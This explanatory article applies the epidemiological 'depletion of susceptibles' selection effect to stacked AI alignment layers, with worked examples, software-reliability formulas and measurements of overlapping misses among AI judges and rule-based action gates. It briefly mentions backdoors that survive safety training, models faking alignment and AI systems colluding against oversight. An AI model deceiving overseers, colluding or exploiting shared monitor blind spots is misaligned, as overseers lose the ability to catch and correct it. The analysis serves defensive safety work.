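# Depletion of susceptibles when AI alignment methods are applied in sequence

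## What depletion of susceptibles means and how it applies to alignment methods

Depletion of susceptibles is a selection effect that epidemiologists see in studies of drugs, vaccines and infections. When a hazard acts on people who differ in how easily it harms them, the most easily harmed tend to drop out early. The people who remain are hardier on average than the original group, even if no individual has become hardier. Forecasters who assume the early rate of harm will continue will therefore predict too many cases.

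The same selection can occur in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend. Developers often combine several methods, such as training a model to behave well, searching it for bad behaviour before release, and monitoring it in use. If each step mostly removes the failures that are easiest to remove, those left for the next step will be harder than the ones its designers tested it on. Multiplying the separate test results will then overestimate the combined protection.

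### Where the idea comes from

Several fields have found the effect independently, under different names. In *Remodelling selection to optimise disease forecasts and policies*, Gomes, Blagborough and colleagues describe a "selective depletion of the most susceptible" and list other names for it, including survivorship bias, frailty variation and selective disappearance. They trace the early theory to a 1920 paper by Greenwood and Yule on hazards for which people have unequal risk.

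In drug safety, the argument goes back to 1989, when Miettinen and Caro considered how the rate of side effects changes as patients stay on a drug. The rate may rise at first, but patients who react badly to the drug get warning symptoms, and some of them stop taking it before anything serious happens. Past some point, the people still on the drug are largely those who tolerate it, so the rate falls with further use. Comparing all current users with non-users then understates the risk to new users, because it averages a few of them with many long-term users who tolerate the drug.

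Moride (1992), in her doctoral thesis at McGill University, *Exposure characterization and risk assessment in pharmacoepidemiology*, set out the theoretical argument and looked for the effect in patients. She chose non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen, because they can cause bleeding in the stomach and upper gut. She used a case-control study, which compares the past of people who have had an event with that of similar people who have not. The cases were 244 patients aged 68 or over admitted to hospital with such bleeding, and the controls were 615 matched patients in hospital for other reasons. Moride used Quebec's prescription database to find which drugs each patient had been dispensed over the three years before admission, and counted a patient as a recent user if a prescription had ended within the last 30 days. She analysed aspirin separately.

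Moride calculated an odds ratio, which is the odds of recent use among the bleeding patients divided by the odds among the controls. For a rare event, it approximates how many times the drug multiplies the risk. The odds ratio for recent use was 22.73 among patients who had not taken these drugs earlier in the three years and 2.98 among those who had. Moride suggested that patients who could not tolerate the drugs had stopped taking them, so the returning users were mostly people who could.

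The direction of that result fits the theory, but its size is not very reliable. Only nine people in the study, eight cases and one control, were recent users with no earlier use, so the 95% confidence interval for the larger ratio runs from 2.84 to 200. If one more control had been in this group, the ratio would have been about 11.

Some other results in the thesis support the selection explanation, and others count against it. The odds ratio fell with the length of use over the previous year, from 5.58 for patients with up to 30 days of use to 1.47 for those with more than 120 days, though the differences could be due to chance. After adjustment for smoking, stomach history and other drugs, past use was associated with lower odds of bleeding (0.66, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.97). Past use of aspirin showed no such pattern. But patients with a history of stomach trouble were no less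 likely to be recent users. They seem to have stayed on the painkillers and added a stomach-protecting medicine. If known stomach trouble did not make people stop taking the drugs, the selection must have worked through complaints that were not recorded, and Moride suggests symptoms short of serious bleeding. She also points out that people with neither past nor current use are probably healthier than average, which would inflate the larger ratio. She and her supervisor, Lucien Abenhaim, published an article on the effect in 1994, also about anti-inflammatory drugs and stomach bleeding.

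The selection also distorts comparisons between groups that lose their high-risk members at different rates. *Depletion-of-susceptibles Bias in Analyses of Intra-season Waning of Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness* (Ray, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) describes this distortion for vaccines. *Consequences of Depletion of Susceptibles for Hazard Ratio Estimators* (Fireman, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) shows with simulated data that the selection pulls hazard ratios, which compare event rates between two groups, towards no difference.

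### The other meaning of the phrase

Epidemiologists also use "depletion of susceptibles" in a simpler sense. As an infection spreads, fewer people are left to infect, so new cases slow down. This happens even if everybody is equally easy to infect.

Gomes and colleagues compare the two meanings in a simple model of a population steadily exposed to some cause of disease. The number of healthy people falls whether or not people differ in susceptibility, but the average susceptibility of those still healthy falls only if they differ. In their example, a uniform population and a mixed one start with the same average susceptibility. With the values they chose, about 12% of the uniform population is still healthy after 30 units of time, against about 44% of the mixed one. By then, the average susceptibility of the healthy people in the mixed population has fallen to about a fifth of its starting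 value.

Researchers do not always distinguish the meanings. In *Depletion-of-susceptibles bias in influenza vaccine waning studies*, Lipsitch, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) give two conditions under which the bias can arise. Some people may catch influenza, and so leave the population at risk, without the researchers noticing. People may also differ in their risk for reasons the analysis does not account for.

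For alignment methods, only the unequal risk is a problem for forecasts. A forecast made by multiplying miss rates together already accounts for later methods finding less because fewer failures remain. It goes wrong when the mix of remaining failures differs from the mix at the start.

### The layers that developers apply

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind current chatbots, first learns to predict very large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model is often erratic and bad at following instructions, so developers train it further. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, survey the main alignment methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then shifts the first model towards outputs that the second model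 scores highly. A variant replaces some or all of the human judges with an AI system that works from a written set of principles. In other methods, researchers look for patterns of activity inside the model that go with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.

Before release, the developer or an outside body can audit the trained model. Testers try to provoke it into misbehaving, by hand or with automated tools, and sometimes inspect its internal workings. If the model does badly, the developer can train it further or withhold it. After release, a monitor, often another AI model, checks inputs and outputs as people use the model and blocks or flags those that look dangerous. Audits and monitors are meant to limit the harm from problems that training may have left in the model.

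A layer is any alignment method or check that developers apply in a sequence, such as a training stage, an audit or a monitor. Stacking layers follows the principle of defence in depth, which engineers use in nuclear power and other dangerous industries. They use several protections in sequence because no single one is reliable enough. Dung and Mai explain its appeal with arithmetic. Suppose each of ten layers fails one time in ten, and disaster requires all ten to fail together. If the failures are independent, disaster happens once in ten billion times. If all ten layers fail in exactly the same circumstances, it happens once in ten times, and nine of the layers add nothing. Real stacks presumably fall between these two cases, and depletion of susceptibles is a way to describe what happens in them.

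### From patients to failures

When the idea is applied to alignment, the population consists of failures instead of patients, where a failure is one unit of misaligned behaviour. An alignment method, called a layer, takes the place of the drug. A failure leaves the population when a layer removes or blocks it, as a patient does by falling ill or stopping the drug. The failures left after a given number of layers are called the residual. A failure's susceptibility to a layer is how readily that layer removes or blocks it, just as a patient's susceptibility is how readily the drug harms them.

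A failure that is susceptible to safety methods is welcome because they can remove it. The failures left after three layers of protection are the ones these methods have trouble removing, whereas the patients who remained on painkillers in Moride's study were, on her reading, the ones who could take them safely.

Patients in a drug study take the same drug, or a close relative of it, repeatedly, so someone who tolerated it last year will probably tolerate it this year. The comparison is limited because alignment layers can differ a good deal from each other. For example, a harmful request in a rare language might get past safety training that included little text in that language, but be caught by a monitor that translates everything before checking it. Resistance builds up in the residual only to the extent that failures that resist one layer also resist the next.

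A layer may also change the failures it doesn't remove, because further training alters the model and could make a surviving failure harder to find. The easiest starting point is pure selection, in which layers only remove failures and leave the rest unchanged.

### An example with easy and hard failures

This example uses invented numbers, chosen to make the effect plain. It starts with 10,000 prompts that make a model misbehave before any layer has acted, and each prompt counts as one failure. Of these, 8,000 are easy, meaning any layer misses only 10% of them, and 2,000 are hard, meaning any layer misses 90% of them. Three layers act in turn, under pure selection, and chance plays no part beyond those percentages.

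When applied alone to the original 10,000 failures, a layer misses 800 easy ones and 1,800 hard ones. Its miss rate, the share of the original failures it leaves in place when applied alone, is therefore 26%, and all three layers have this same rate. An analyst who knows only the miss rate and assumes that the layers miss failures independently will multiply 26% by 26% by 26% and expect 1.8% of the failures, or about 176, to get through. This figure is the naive product.

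In fact, 1,466 failures get through. The first layer performs as it did in its test and leaves 2,600. Of those, 1,800 are hard, so 69% of the failures reaching the second layer are hard, compared with 20% in its test. The second layer removes 720 easy failures and 180 hard ones, which leaves 1,700 for the third layer. Only 80 of those are easy.

| Layers applied | Easy failures left | Hard failures left | Total left | Share of original failures | Naive product | Hard share of residual |
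|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| One | 800 | 1,800 | 2,600 | 26% | 26% | 69% |
| Two | 80 | 1,620 | 1,700 | 17% | 6.8% | 95% |
| Three | 8 | 1,458 | 1,466 | 14.7% | 1.8% | over 99% |

The joint miss rate, the share of the original failures that every layer misses, is 14.7%, about eight times the naive product of the layers' individual miss rates. None of the layers got worse. The third still removes nine in ten of the easy failures that reach it, as it would if it were applied first.

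Each layer reduces both the total number of failures and the number of hard ones, which falls from 2,000 to 1,458. The share of hard failures in the last column rises only because the layers remove easy failures much faster, so the rise doesn't mean that the layers do damage. The second and third layers were worth adding because they removed 1,134 failures that a single layer would have let through. But the forecast was too low. A developer who decided that the model was safe enough because 1.8% of failures would survive has released it with 14.7% remaining.

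### What counts as one failure

The example counted inputs, which is often practical because testers can assemble thousands of prompts and check which ones still produce misbehaviour. But the mix of easy and hard failures then depends on the collection of prompts as much as on the model. A tester who gathers mostly well-known tricks will have a large share of easy failures and get an optimistic result. Also, 14.7% of the failing prompts may not account for 14.7% of the harm, since the hard prompts may be ones that hardly any user would type, or the ones a determined attacker would look for.

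An analyst could instead count behaviours within one model, such as flattering the user, inventing sources or concealing a mistake. A behaviour counts as removed once the model shows it less often than some agreed rate. The claim is then that the kinds of misbehaviour left after several layers are mostly ones that no layer handles well. This is closer to what people worry about when they ask whether a model is aligned. However, percentages are a poor measure here because the list of behaviours is short and the way it is divided is arbitrary, so deception could count as one behaviour or as twenty.

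A case that Dung and Mai cite shows how much it can matter whether failures are counted by behaviour or by input. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that three standard methods together (human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour, and training against adversarial prompts) could fail to remove a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger. The backdoor is a single failure when counted by behaviour, but when counted by input, every prompt that contains the trigger is a failure. A test set without such prompts would therefore find no failures.

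The third option is to count whole models, meaning the candidates that a developer's training runs produce or could have produced. A failure is then a misaligned candidate, and a layer removes it when the developer catches the problem and discards the model. This may be the unit that matters for the most serious risks, where the concern is whether the model about to be deployed is misaligned at all. It is also the hardest to measure, because a developer usually has one finished model rather than thousands and so has to estimate the miss rate as a probability instead of counting failures.

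For whole models, the joint miss rate in the example would mean that 14.7% of misaligned candidates pass all three layers, not that 14.7% of released models are misaligned. If 10 in every 100 candidates are misaligned and the layers never reject a sound one, about 1.6% of the models that pass are misaligned. The naive product would have put this figure at about 0.2%.

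## Why each layer removes a smaller share than its separate test predicts

The example with easy and hard failures used two levels of difficulty and three identical layers, but the effect doesn't depend on either. A short formula covers any spread of difficulty and any pair of layers. It uses the two layers' miss rates and a measure of how far the failures that are hard for one layer are also hard for the other. The formula comes from 1980s software engineering research on how much more reliable a critical system becomes when it runs several separately written programs.

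### The formula for two layers

Layer A might catch a given failure i on one occasion and miss it on another, because a different team of testers would have tried different prompts, or because a monitor's verdict changes with small differences in wording. The difficulty of failure i for layer A, written θA(i), is the probability that A misses it. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) define difficulty this way for software faults in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. If the detection method is to run the program on a set of randomly drawn inputs, a fault's difficulty is the proportion of such sets that would fail to reveal it.

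A's miss rate is E[θA], the average of θA over the original failures. Suppose that A and B act independently on each failure, so that whether A misses it does not change the probability that B does. The probability that both miss failure i is then θA(i) times θB(i), and the joint miss rate is the average of that product over the original failures, E[θA θB].

The naive product multiplies the two averages instead. In general this gives a different number, and the covariance of θA and θB is, by definition, the difference. So:

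E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the failures that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. It is negative if they tend to be easy for B, and zero if neither tendency prevails.

B only meets the failures that A missed, which are a share E[θA] of the original ones. Dividing by that share gives B's conditional miss rate:

E[θA θB] / E[θA] = E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) / E[θA]

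Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, give the same expression for pairs of programs. In the example with 8,000 easy failures and 2,000 hard ones, the covariance is 0.1024, so the second layer's conditional miss rate is 0.26 + 0.1024/0.26, or about 65%. This matches the count, since 1,700 of the 2,600 failures that reached the second layer got past it.

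### Why independence on each failure is not enough

Two layers can act independently on each failure but not overall. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and one condition, picked at random with equal odds, applies to both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time, so multiplying gives 0.25 for two tails. The correct probability is 0.26, the average of 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) and 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6).

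The coins don't affect each other, but both depend on a condition that the observer doesn't know. Seeing the first coin land tails makes the 0.6 condition more likely, which raises the probability of tails on the second coin from 0.50 to 0.52. With alignment layers, the unknown condition is which failure has come up. A failure that the first layer misses is more likely to be a hard one, and if failures that are hard for the first layer also tend to be hard for the second, the second layer is more likely to miss it too.

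Keeping two safety teams from knowing each other's methods doesn't justify multiplying their miss rates. At best, it makes their misses independent for any given failure.

Popov and Littlewood show that two programs written by different teams, which fail independently on any given input, can lose that independence when testers debug both with the same set of test inputs. If the set lacks the inputs that would expose a problem, the problem stays in both programs. In the most extreme case, half of the possible test sets would certainly expose the problem and the other half never would. Each program then has a 50% chance of still failing on the affected input. Multiplying these chances gives a 25% chance that both fail, but they fail together 50% of the time.

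Two monitors trained on the same collection of harmful prompts could be in a similar position. Their joint miss rate would include both Cov(θA, θB) and the average covariance between their misses on the same failure. This second term is probably positive in most cases, although Popov and Littlewood note that it could in theory be negative when the two programs were developed by different methods. The calculations below leave it out, so they may understate the problem for layers with shared training data.

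### Repeating one method

If a developer applies the same method twice, for example by rerunning an automated audit with fresh random choices, then θA and θB are equal for every failure. The covariance is then the variance of θ, which is zero if every failure is equally difficult and positive otherwise. Whenever it is positive, the naive product is too optimistic.

Each further run removes the same share of what reaches it as the run before, or a smaller share, because each run leaves a mix that is harder to remove.

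The size of the effect depends on how widely difficulty varies, which a miss rate doesn't measure. The beta distribution is a convenient way to see how much this variation matters. It describes a quantity between 0 and 1 using two parameters, a and b. Its average is a/(a+b), and the larger a+b is, the more closely the values cluster around that average. Nicola and Goyal (1990), in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*, proposed a model based on this distribution for programs whose failures are correlated.

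The distribution makes the effect of selection easy to calculate. Before any layer has acted, the relative frequency of failures with difficulty θ is proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1). A failure with difficulty θ survives a layer with probability θ, so among the survivors the frequency is proportional to the same expression multiplied by θ. This is again a beta distribution, with a+1 in place of a. Every layer adds one to a and leaves b alone, so after n layers the conditional miss rate of the next one is:

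(a + n) / (a + b + n)

A single layer can have the same 26% miss rate on two different populations of failures. In the first, a is 0.26 and b is 0.74, so difficulty varies widely, and many failures are either almost always caught or almost always missed. In the second, a is 2.6 and b is 7.4, so most failures have difficulties fairly close to the average.

| | Wide spread (a=0.26, b=0.74) | Narrow spread (a=2.6, b=7.4) | Naive product |
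|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of the first layer | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| Conditional miss rate of the second | 63% | 33% | 26% |
| Conditional miss rate of the third | 75% | 38% | 26% |
| Joint miss rate after three layers | 12.3% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Joint miss rate after ten layers | 5.2% | 0.04% | 0.00014% |

Three layers let through nearly four times as many failures in the population with the wide spread as in the one with the narrow spread. A developer who had tested only one layer could not tell which population they were dealing with. Even with the narrow spread, where the correlation between two layers' misses is only 0.09, the joint miss rate after three layers is almost twice the naive product.

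The beta distribution was chosen for convenience, and real failures may not follow it. The population of easy and hard failures has the same average difficulty as the widely spread beta population and nearly the same variance. After three layers, the shares remaining are fairly close, at 14.7% of the easy-and-hard population and 12.3% of the beta one. After fifty layers, they would be about 0.1% and 1.6%, because the beta distribution includes some failures that are almost impossible to catch. Results for the first two or three layers therefore give little guidance about a long series of repeated checks.

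The naive product can also be further off when miss rates are low. If a method with miss rate m is applied twice, the joint miss rate can be anywhere from m squared (the naive product) to m. The naive product is therefore too low by at most a factor of 2 when m is 50%, but by as much as a factor of 100 when m is 1%.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a small invented example of this for programs. There are five possible inputs and four programs that a team might write. One input accounts for 99% of use, and every program handles it correctly. On each of the four rare inputs, a randomly chosen program has between a 10% and 70% chance of failing. Overall, it fails on 0.58% of uses. Two independently chosen programs both fail on 0.37% of uses, but multiplying their separate failure rates gives 0.0034%, about 110 times too small. The second program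 is worth having, but it removes only about a third of the first one's failures, while a test on typical inputs would suggest that it removes more than 99%.

### Failures that no layer can remove

Some failures might have a difficulty of one for every available layer. For instance, if every check uses only a model's written output, they will all miss a problem that never shows up in writing. If such failures make up a share f of the original population, the joint miss rate cannot fall below f, however many layers the developer adds.

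Suppose f is 2%, and each layer misses 24.5% of the rest. One layer tested alone has a miss rate of 26%, as before. Three layers leave 3.4% of the failures, and ten leave almost exactly 2%, whereas multiplying ten miss rates of 26% gives about one in 700,000. A miss rate of 26% in a single test is compatible with any f from zero to 26%. If f is 26%, the first layer removes every failure that can be removed and the others remove none, as in Dung and Mai's case of ten layers that all fail in the same circumstances.

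Eckhardt and Lee found a floor on the failure rate in a slightly different setting, where several programs vote and the system acts on the majority's answer. If most programmers would get a certain input wrong, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely. For one hypothetical set of difficulties, no number of programs could bring the failure rate below five in a million. For another, the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose when more were added.

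The second problem doesn't apply to layers in a sequence, at least under pure selection, where a single catch removes a failure. An extra layer might catch nothing new, but it can't increase the joint miss rate.

### The order of the layers

Under pure selection, the order of the layers does not affect the final residual. The probability that failure i survives layers A, B and C is θA(i) θB(i) θC(i), which is the same in any order. The expected number of remaining failures and their expected mix of easy and hard ones are therefore also the same. This assumes that A does not change how difficult the remaining failures are for B. If it does, the order can matter.

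### Where the formula came from

Eckhardt and Lee studied a method for making software more reliable, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system chooses its output by a vote among the versions. Engineers had long used duplicate parts in hardware and calculated the benefit by multiplying failure rates. That often works for hardware because the parts mostly wear out independently. Programs fail because of design mistakes, and Eckhardt and Lee argued that more programmers will make mistakes in handling some inputs than others.

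They represented this by the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on a given input, which plays the same role as θ. They proved that separately written programs fail independently only if this proportion is the same for practically all inputs. To see how much variation in the proportion might matter, they assumed a distribution in which every program handles the same 99% or so of inputs correctly, and between 1% and 10% of programs fail on each of the rest. The average program then fails about twice in 10,000 uses. A voting system would need 17 programs to get below one failure in a billion uses, whereas the calculation that assumes independence gives five. They had little data, so the distribution was a guess at what real projects look like.

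Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption on real programs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to be accepted, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. More than one version failed on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would imply if they had failed independently.

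Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and did not claim to know why the failures coincided. They suggested that parts of the problem may have been hard for everyone, which is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. They also suggested that compilers and ordinary testing may catch mistakes peculiar to one programmer more easily, so that the shared ones are more likely to remain. That would be depletion of susceptibles before the million tests began.

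According to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, Knight and Leveson examined every possible group of three versions and found that majority voting was still, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single version. But some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

### What changes when the methods differ

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to teams that use different development methods. An input that often causes failures under one method may rarely cause them under another, so θA and θB are no longer the same. Their covariance can then be zero, which makes the naive product correct, or negative, which makes the product too pessimistic because B removes a larger share of the failures that A missed than of all failures.

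It would be risky to count on a negative correlation. The 2001 review reports that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental data. It was positive in Knight and Leveson's data and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the review calls rather contrived. The review concludes that no one could justify assuming a negative correlation for a real project at the time. Even someone who argues that two methods work on different principles would need evidence that different inputs are hard for them.

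The 2000 paper by Littlewood and colleagues applies the same mathematics to finding faults in a single program. This is closer to alignment, where several methods act in turn on one model. Its theorems on using one method twice and on using two different methods match the results above, with faults in place of failures. They also hold if each fault counts in proportion to how often it makes the program fail.

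### The railway-signalling experiment

The paper tests these ideas on data from a study of railway-signalling software. Researchers had visited companies that make such software and noticed that code checking (reading the program without running it) and functional testing (running it to see whether it behaves as it should) seemed to find different faults. However, the companies differed in the difficulty of their projects and the skill of their staff, and in practice they did not keep the two methods separate.

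The researchers therefore built simulated versions of both tasks and recruited 88 computer science students, training half as checkers and half as testers. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Each participant examined two programs, each with eight planted faults based on real ones from the company visits. Either method could in principle find any of the 16 faults.

The proportion of checkers who missed a fault is an estimate of how hard the fault is to find by checking, and likewise for testers and testing. Some faults were much harder to find by one method than by the other. In Program 2, 15% of checkers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another. Littlewood and colleagues used these proportions to calculate what share of the faults each combination of methods would miss.

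| Share of faults left | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking once | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| Testing once | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Checking and testing, naive product | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Checking and testing, from the formula | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Checking twice | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Testing twice | 28.2% | 32.9% |

In Program 2 the covariance is negative (−0.038), so the two methods together miss fewer faults than the naive product predicts. A tester would miss about 41% of the faults that a checker had missed, compared with 49% of all the faults. A second checker would miss about 58% of the faults the first had missed, compared with 44% of all the faults. In Program 1 the covariance is slightly positive (0.004), so the two methods together miss slightly more faults than the naive product predicts, but with this number of participants the difference could easily be due to chance.

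No participant in the experiment checked a program after someone else had tested it, or the reverse, so the figures for combinations are calculated by assuming that a checker and a tester miss any given fault independently. The figures for repeating a method are also too high by something like half a percentage point, because the square of an estimated proportion is, on average, higher than the square of the true one. This error is much too small to change which combination is best. More seriously, the experiment used only 16 faults, chosen by the researchers, and the participants were students. The experiment shows that negative covariance can occur with realistic faults, but not how common it is.

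### Why different methods can beat repetition

In both programs, one round of checking and one of testing would leave fewer faults than two rounds of either, even though the covariance was slightly positive in Program 1. A short calculation explains why this is to be expected. The square of any number is at least zero, so the average of (θA − θB) squared is at least zero too. Expanding the square and rearranging gives:

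E[θA θB] ≤ ½ (E[θA²] + E[θB²])

E[θA²] is the share of faults left by using A twice, and E[θB²] is the share left by using B twice. The mixed pair leaves the average of these two shares minus half the average squared difference between θA and θB, which Littlewood and colleagues use as a measure of how diverse two methods are. A squared difference can't be negative, so the mixed pair never leaves more than the average of the two repeated pairs, whatever the sign of the covariance, and can't be worse than both of them.

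Showing that the mixed pair beats both repeated pairs requires an additional condition, called indifference. Using A twice must leave the same share of faults as using B twice. The average of the two shares then equals each of them, and the mixed pair leaves fewer faults than either repeated pair, unless each fault is as difficult for A as for B.

Combining two different layers with equal miss rates can work worse than using one of them twice. Suppose half the failures are easy to catch and half are hard. Layer A misses 20% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, while layer B misses 5% and 45%, so both miss 25% overall. Using A twice leaves 6.5% of the failures, using A and then B leaves 7.25%, and using B twice leaves 10.25%. A developer who saw the equal test results and replaced the second use of A with B for the sake of diversity would let more failures through. This is a counterexample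 to the 2001 review's claim that mixing methods always helps if the reliability of the individual programs stays fixed.

Large differences in quality can also outweigh diversity. The review describes a manager who picks the best available method and then looks for a second one with very different weaknesses. If the second method is much worse overall, it may miss so many of the failures that got past the first that using the best method twice would have been better. Conversely, two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses can outperform a pair of better ones.

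Littlewood and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes achieve indifference by adjusting the effort they put into each method. In the railway case, testers could have spent longer and tried more cases until testing was as effective as checking, both when used once and when used twice. With several methods, they advise using all of them and spreading the effort as evenly as possible. Given five rounds and three methods, for example, using two methods twice and the other once is better than using one of them three times. The proof for several methods also requires indifference, now between any two plans that differ only in which method takes which role.

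The difficulty of each fault in a new program is usually unknown, so the paper also groups faults into classes. Four of the 16 railway faults involved code for train subroutes. Checkers missed 70% of these and 33% of the others, while testers missed 29% of the subroute faults and 55% of the others. With both programs pooled, the class averages alone predict that 18.8% of faults remain after checking and testing, almost the same as the 18.9% calculated from individual faults. For checking twice, they predict 20.7%, but the calculation from individual faults gives 24.4%. The class averages treat all the faults in a class as equally difficult, which hides part of the variance that makes repetition less effective.

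This affects the paper's example of a case where repeating one method works better than combining two. In a hypothetical program where half the faults involve subroutes, testing twice would leave 19.2% of faults, based on the class averages, and checking once and testing once would leave 19.4%. But if the faults within each class vary as much as they did in the experiment, testing twice would leave about 23%, while checking and testing would still leave about 19%.

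## Whether AI safeguards miss the same failures

Testing each safeguard separately can't show whether the failures that are hard for one to catch are also hard for another. Researchers have studied this by working out what each alignment technique depends on, and by running several checks on the same cases and counting how often they miss the same failures.

All the counts come from run-time checks, which examine a model's inputs, its outputs, or the actions it is about to take. Several of the models are small or old. None of the counts measures alignment training, so they are at best indirect evidence about training methods.

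### What seven alignment techniques depend on

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven failure modes. A failure mode, in their sense, is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to keep an AI system safe. Their list of techniques includes training on human feedback (RLHF), training on feedback from another AI system (RLAIF), and representation engineering, which strengthens or weakens patterns of activity inside a model. It also includes:

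- weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model and hopes that the model will end up better than its supervisor
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and a new model learns from their combined work
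- Scientist AI, a proposed kind of system that explains observations and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals

For every technique and every condition, Dung and Mai asked whether the condition could defeat the technique. The table gives their answers.

| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
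| Safety costs more than developers will pay | no | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AI systems collude against oversight | no | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave widely | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
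| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Alignment training generalises in dangerous ways | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share nearly all their failure modes. The only difference is that RLHF isn't vulnerable to AI systems colluding over feedback, because its feedback comes directly from people. All three techniques adjust a pretrained model using feedback, so they depend on the feedback being right and on the model learning the intended lesson from it. If supervisors can't tell a very capable model's true answers from its false ones, any of the three may reward the false ones. A developer who already uses RLHF doesn't protect against any more of the failure modes on this list by adding RLAIF.

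Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate could in theory expose a deceptive model, and of the conditions that could defeat debate, only dangerous generalisation could also defeat representation engineering. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes in the table, but they are expensive and may be hard to combine with the rest. Techniques with different weaknesses can back each other up only if a developer can apply them to the same model. Dung and Mai point out that debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment together, whereas developers now pretrain a model first and align it afterwards.

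The entries are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory and uncertain. Some entries conflict with the paper's text. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in the text Dung and Mai write that it may be prone to both. They also count extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, while the table marks this as unclear. They chose conditions that could affect many techniques and left out those specific to one, which probably makes the techniques look more alike than they are. For example, debate would fail if people found falsehoods as easy to argue for as truths, but this wouldn't affect RLHF.

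Even if every entry is correct, a yes-or-no table can only suggest a positive covariance. Suppose two techniques each miss 10% of ordinary misaligned models and 80% of those that start deceiving early in training, with independent misses within each group. If a tenth of misaligned models deceive early, each technique misses 17% overall. Multiplying those rates gives 2.9%, but the joint miss rate is 7.3%, about two and a half times as high. If only one in a hundred deceives early, the joint miss rate is 1.6% and the product is 1.1%. The table would have the same two entries in both cases, so measuring the overlap requires counting the models that both techniques miss.

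### Rules and language-model judges on the same actions

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a database or publish a password in one step, so developers often put gates in front of it that check each action before it runs. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five gates on 560 harmful actions that they should have blocked. One gate was a set of 174 rules from Yang's own software, AgentTrust, that look for patterns in the text of an action. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, each used as a judge. Each harmful action counts as one failure.

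Two of the Claude judges, Haiku and Opus, each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. Opus missed about half of the actions that Haiku had missed, nearly five times its overall miss rate. The rule layer alone did slightly worse than either judge, missing 13.4%, but its misses overlapped much less with those of Opus. Both missed 1.3% of the actions, compared with the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Opus missed about 9% of the actions that the rules had missed, close to its overall miss rate.

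To compare stacks, Yang asks how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate, if each of them had the stack's typical miss rate. The answer is the number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and Opus, the ratio is just over 2. The scale is logarithmic, so with a typical miss rate of 10%, 1.3 layers would let through 5% of failures and two layers would let through 1%.

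A pair with complete overlap scores 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. Otherwise it scores higher, because the better layer's own miss rate is below the pair's typical rate. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score next to each result. For all 560 actions, with verdicts that ask for human review counted as misses, this minimum is between 1.01 and 1.17 for every pair. By this count, pairs of judges score 1.2 to 1.4. All four judges together score 1.65, which is less than the 1.9 to 2.1 scored by the rules with any one judge.

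A request for human review stops an action only if a person is there to deal with it, so it can be counted as either a catch or a miss. GPT-5.5 asked for review often, and its miss rate is 1.4% if the requests count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The figures above for Haiku, Opus and the rules count them as catches. With that definition, pairs of judges score 1.2 to 1.6 and pairs with the rules score 1.8 to 2.1, so the gap between the two kinds of pair remains.

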